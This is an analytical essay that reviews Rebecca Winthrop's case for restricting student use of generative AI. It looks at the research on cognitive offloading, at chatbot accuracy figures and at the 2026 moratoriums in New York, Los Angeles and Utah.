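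The last step of Winthrop's argument, in which students come to rely on AI more and more, has the least support. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 university students in science and technical subjects. Those who trusted and routinely used generative AI reported less reflection and critical thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle" much like Winthrop's. But students who were less inclined to reflect may have taken up AI most eagerly, and a survey can't show which explanation is right. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether learning gains last, and the trials they reviewed were too short to show whether harm does, so "stunting" remains a prediction.

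### How accurate chatbots are

On the podcast she and colleagues made for the January launch, Winthrop said that "your average chat bot is maybe about 70% accurate" and that expensive ones reach 85%. She was citing a test across 57 subjects that she didn't name, almost certainly Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law. When OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers in March 2023, it reported MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

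Her figures closely match those scores but were out of date when she gave them. In May 2024, OpenAI began giving free users limited access to GPT-4o, for which it reported 88.7%. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o. The test consists of exam questions, many at college level, so even in 2023 it didn't measure how often a chatbot misleads a student discussing her homework.

The outdated figures matter most for Winthrop's argument about inequality. She told GBH that, for the first time in the history of education technology, schools "will have to pay more for more accurate information". Paid models are still generally better, but the gap of about 15 points she described dates from 2023. Her worry about students who can't recognize a wrong answer applies to any chatbot that still makes mistakes. But better accuracy doesn't help with offloading and may make it worse, because students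 have less reason to check the work of a chatbot that is nearly always right than one that is wrong 30% of the time.

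## Whether schools should ban, adopt or delay chatbots

School districts have had to set rules for chatbots before anyone knows whether the harm Winthrop fears is lasting, and the two largest in the United States have now changed course twice. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City blocked it the next month. According to Tech Policy Press' *America's two largest school districts impose AI moratoriums* (2026), New York's then-chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT by May 2023, and Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August. Four months was too short to learn how ChatGPT affected students, so New York can't have had much evidence for either decision. Both districts announced moratoriums on student use on September 2, 2026, and Winthrop defended them in her Brookings essay six days later.

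### What New York, Los Angeles and Utah decided

Chancellor Kamar Samuels' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says New York's moratorium bars student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Other accounts describe the grades differently. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) gives pre-K through eighth grade, Tech Policy Press starts at kindergarten, and Winthrop's essay refers only to "student AI use in public schools".

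High school students may still use generative AI in career-readiness courses and in five pilots open to up to 50,000 students. In one pilot, students spend 15 minutes a week on Quill, a program for practicing close reading and the use of evidence. All high school students must also take two 45-minute classes on how AI works and what can go wrong with it. The city prohibits companion chatbots in every grade.

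The Los Angeles moratorium is broader, because it applies to every grade, but district officials adopted it with less discussion. Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators imposed it on their own authority and that school board members found out at a committee meeting. The moratorium bars students from using generative AI on district devices. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that students aged 13 or older could previously use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship. Teachers may still use AI, and the district has no policy yet for student-owned devices.

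Winthrop's essay at one point overstates Utah's law by calling it a ban. The Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) requires the state board of education to write a model policy, which districts must adopt or adapt by July 2027. Under that policy, students may use generative AI to complete academic work only if a teacher authorizes it for a specific purpose. The law is stricter about screens, and through third grade it prohibits nearly all classroom screen time that does not involve a teacher. Its sponsor, Ariel Defay, said in Route Fifty's *Fewer phones and more books* (2026) that young children should learn to read and do math first and use more technology in later grades.

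### The cases for restricting and for adopting

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own" and that AI companies are in schools to make a profit. On this view, companies should have to show that a product helps children before schools use it, and children lose little by waiting. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, hopes a moratorium will produce ideas for building safe school products. "Right now, we're just not even close," she told Alyson Klein (2026) in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, said restrictions can also push companies to remove the worst features. This seems plausible in a district as large as New York's, which is switching off the generative features of roughly 38 products.

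Many campaigners want a much longer pause. In April, more than 250 experts called on Mamdani to impose a five-year moratorium, according to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026). Class Size Matters (2026), a New York advocacy group, quoted the task force's conclusion about risks and benefits in a letter asking the city for an immediate pause. Winthrop's work has therefore helped a campaign that demands more than she has endorsed. In a June webinar, Brookings' *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2026), she described a call for a five-year national moratorium as a sign that parents had lost trust, but did not say whether she agreed.

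The case for adopting AI now is partly about fairness. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit concerned with technology and equity, called New York's decision a "knee-jerk reaction". He told Alyson Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, that children from middle- and upper-income families will learn to use AI anyway, and that poor children "will be the ones who will suffer". He also thinks schools can use AI to help students think critically and need to let them try it before high school.

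MacKenzie Price, a co-founder of the private Alpha School, said in Modern Wisdom's *Alpha School* (2025) that one person teaching children at "wildly different levels of understanding just fundamentally doesn't work". She argued that software can give each child material at the right level and pace. Her students spend up to two hours a day on it, and tuition is $45,000 to $75,000 a year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026).

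Price and Winthrop gave a joint interview in August 2025 on a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Price and Winthrop's *Scaling Laws* (2025). Price explained how her school, Alpha School, uses "predictive AI", and Winthrop summarized efforts around the world. Their views overlap. Alpha School's *Alpha bans ChatGPT in academics* rules out the general-purpose chatbot that worries Winthrop most. A parent who reviewed the school for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* after a year there found no generative AI in the learning platform, which he compared to a "turbocharged spreadsheet checklist". Price also told EdTech Insiders that motivation is 90% of what makes a great learner, a view similar to the argument of *The Disengaged Teen*. She makes a good case for narrow software, but her school's example offers little support for giving students chatbots.

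The evidence for the Alpha model is also weaker than the school suggests. The school cites a Harvard study in which an AI tutor doubled engagement, but the students were in a university physics course. The study's lead author, Greg Kestin, told Scientific American that students who learn and take tests under similar conditions can end up with "brittle knowledge" that they can't apply elsewhere. Alpha's students might also do well at many other schools, because their parents can afford $45,000 a year.

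### Winthrop's reasons for going slow

Winthrop borrowed her motto from a district leader who audited screen time across his schools and reviewed how teachers taught before introducing new tools. She thinks other districts should slow down because the risks are real, because they can make exceptions for good uses, and because technology companies have lost parents' trust.

Winthrop's new evidence of risk comes from Estonia's AI Leap, where students in grades 11 and 12 used the app. New York's moratorium ends at grade 8, so the Estonian results mostly support caution with older students, whom New York still allows to use some AI. For younger children, Winthrop relies on the principle that students must learn to think before they use tools that think for them. I find this persuasive for a seven-year-old learning to read, but a district can't use it to determine the age at which students are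 ready for those tools.

The moratoriums also stop some of the uses Winthrop favors. In June, she said rigorous research had found that a math tutor built on Google's Gemini could be "incredibly effective" in short sessions, but a seventh grader in New York can't use such a tutor at school this year. The city's decision affects Amira Learning, a literacy program that uses AI, as well. Most of Winthrop's evidence concerns the difference between narrow and wide use, but these districts have mainly set different rules for students and teachers.

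One practical argument for their approach is that a district can check who is using a product more easily than it can judge whether the product is narrow enough. Narrow products can also fail. In Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026), Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor in New York, described a Bronx class using an AI tutor to turn fractions into decimals. He said many students eventually got the right answers, but few understood what they were doing, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to help.

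To preserve good uses of AI, Winthrop would make exceptions for assistive technology for students with learning differences, translation for students learning English, and computer science and career courses. Teachers could also keep using AI themselves. She admires a Dutch program in which teachers choose a problem and work with researchers and technologists to build a tool for it, such as an early warning system for children who may struggle with handwriting.

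New York's exceptions match her list closely. Utah exempts technology in a student's disability plan and courses that depend on technology from its screen limits, but does not mention students learning English. Exceptions like these are fairly easy to write because a school knows which students and courses they cover. It is harder to write rules for features inside everyday software. Victor Lee, the Stanford scholar who studied cheating, told Alyson Klein that generative AI is now "hard to disentangle" from other programs. It suggests words in some messaging apps and summarizes Google searches. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the search summaries, but students can hardly avoid reading an answer at the top of the page.

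Exempting teachers from limits on AI also carries risks. Winthrop writes that many of the best examples involve adults using AI to support students, and the tutoring trial she likes supports this. But Turkish students became less motivated when their teachers had a chatbot, and by Winthrop's figure, half of American students suspect their teachers of handing over their work to AI. In a 2025 national poll of 1,005 adults, respondents also "especially soured" on teachers using AI to prepare lesson plans, according to Education Week (2025). If lost trust is a reason to limit students' use, it is also a reason to limit teachers' use, or at least to tell families about it. Utah's model policy requires schools to notify parents in writing when teachers use generative AI for instruction or assessment.

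### Parents' trust

Winthrop writes that 83% of parents believe children need to learn to think critically without relying on AI. She does not name the survey, and searches found neither it nor a source for her statement that half the tools in a Utah audit broke student privacy agreements. An editor's note says that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Notebook helped to find sources for the essay and lightly copyedit it, after which Winthrop revised the output and a person checked the facts. This is consistent with her views, since she already knows how to research and write, but readers have more need to see where a number came from when software has helped with the search.

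Even if the 83% figure is right, it does not show that parents want schools to stop using AI. A parent could agree that children should learn to think for themselves and still want a chatbot in ninth-grade biology. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports a survey of 720 parents of children aged 12 to 18. In the survey, 34.0% said AI would help their child's education in the long run and 36.2% said it would harm it. Only 13.5% said schools should not teach responsible AI use at all.

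The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents support pausing AI in schools by 3 to 1* offers better support for Winthrop. Its poll found that most parents of children at every grade level favored a pause. Parents can favor a pause and still want lessons about AI, because students can learn about it without using it. Winthrop wants much the same. In June she said that AI literacy should start early and "does not need screens", and that a seventh grader who learns to prompt today's ChatGPT will find very different tools when they enter the workforce.

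She also cites the roughly 6,500 public comments on New York's draft AI guidance. Chalkbeat reported more than 6,000 by May 8, the last day for feedback, so the number is about right. But 48% of them came from educators and 42% from parents, which makes them weaker evidence about parents than her essay implies. Campaigners had also organized, and Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* (2026) offered readers a ready-made sentence asking for a two-year moratorium. The comments show that some people felt strongly, but they don't measure how many parents agreed.

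They did change the policy, which supports Winthrop's point that policymakers rarely succeed when they work against families. "We missed the mark," Samuels said. He had expected fear of the technology but found anger and a lack of trust in institutions and companies. Los Angeles had its own reason for distrust. The district launched Ed, an AI assistant for students, in March 2024, and soon withdrew it after the company behind it went bankrupt and a whistleblower raised concerns about student data.

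A moratorium won't restore trust by itself. Vilcarino (2026) reports in *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* that 57% of 1,511 public school parents polled in February 2026 said nobody had asked for their views on AI in schools. Keri Rodrigues, whose National Parents Union commissioned the poll, complained that New York parents "got a policy handed to them after the fact". In Los Angeles, even the school board didn't know. Winthrop advises bringing families into the decision, and by that standard both districts still fall short.

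In *Enhancing student agency through school AI councils* (2026), Winthrop also proposes councils that give students a meaningful part in decisions about AI. She told humanistxyz, in *We're Raising the First AI Generation. They're Pushing Back*, that every school should have one with real influence over the tools it adopts. She said students have their own reasons to object to AI, including its effect on the climate, their job prospects and artists' work. But a school council has little to decide while the district bars nearly every tool. New York's plan to put students on a citywide coalition may give them more influence this year.

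### What a pause can and cannot do

Much of the wide use that Winthrop fears happens on students' own phones, which the moratoriums hardly affect. A 15-year-old in Los Angeles can't open a chatbot on a school laptop, but she can use one on her phone that evening to write her essay. In the worst case, students are left with only unsupervised tools. Utah's law does more about homework, since its framework for elementary schools prohibits assignments that need the internet.

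Winthrop's partial reply is that companies should have to make products safe for children, wherever children use them. In a June webinar she said she wanted to "abolish this idea of responsible AI use", because it means students have to work out which tools will harm them and get blamed if they are wrong. She also thinks schools should protect time for students to be face to face, which a moratorium can help with even if nothing changes at home. In the same webinar she called the whole conversation about cheating and "banning and catching" the wrong direction. She was talking about policing students, so this doesn't contradict her support for the moratoriums ten weeks later, but it suggests she would judge the moratoriums by what teachers do with the time.

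She has not answered Brizard's point about inequality, although she raised it herself in 2025 as a problem with bans. At the June webinar, Andreas Schleicher, the education director of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, cited its study of five-year-olds. Children from disadvantaged homes had more access to devices than those from privileged homes, whose parents were more likely to read to them. If the same is true of chatbots, poor children may need an adult to help them use chatbots well more than they need access. A moratorium would then protect them from some bad use at school but also remove one of their few chances to learn better habits, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

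It is also unclear what would end the pause. Winthrop says policymakers should first make sure that the technology "genuinely serves children's learning and development", but she gives no test for that. A useful test would be whether students who had used a tool for a school year did better on an exam taken without AI than similar students who had not used it, and were still willing to try hard problems on their own. New York's software review currently checks privacy and security, not whether a product helps students learn, although the city plans to expand the review.

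New York's coalition is due to make recommendations in April 2027. It can draw on the five pilots, but all of them are in high schools, so they won't show whether a seventh grader would be better off with a math tutor. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios. Without trials in the younger grades, districts could end a pause of any length knowing little more about those children than when it began.
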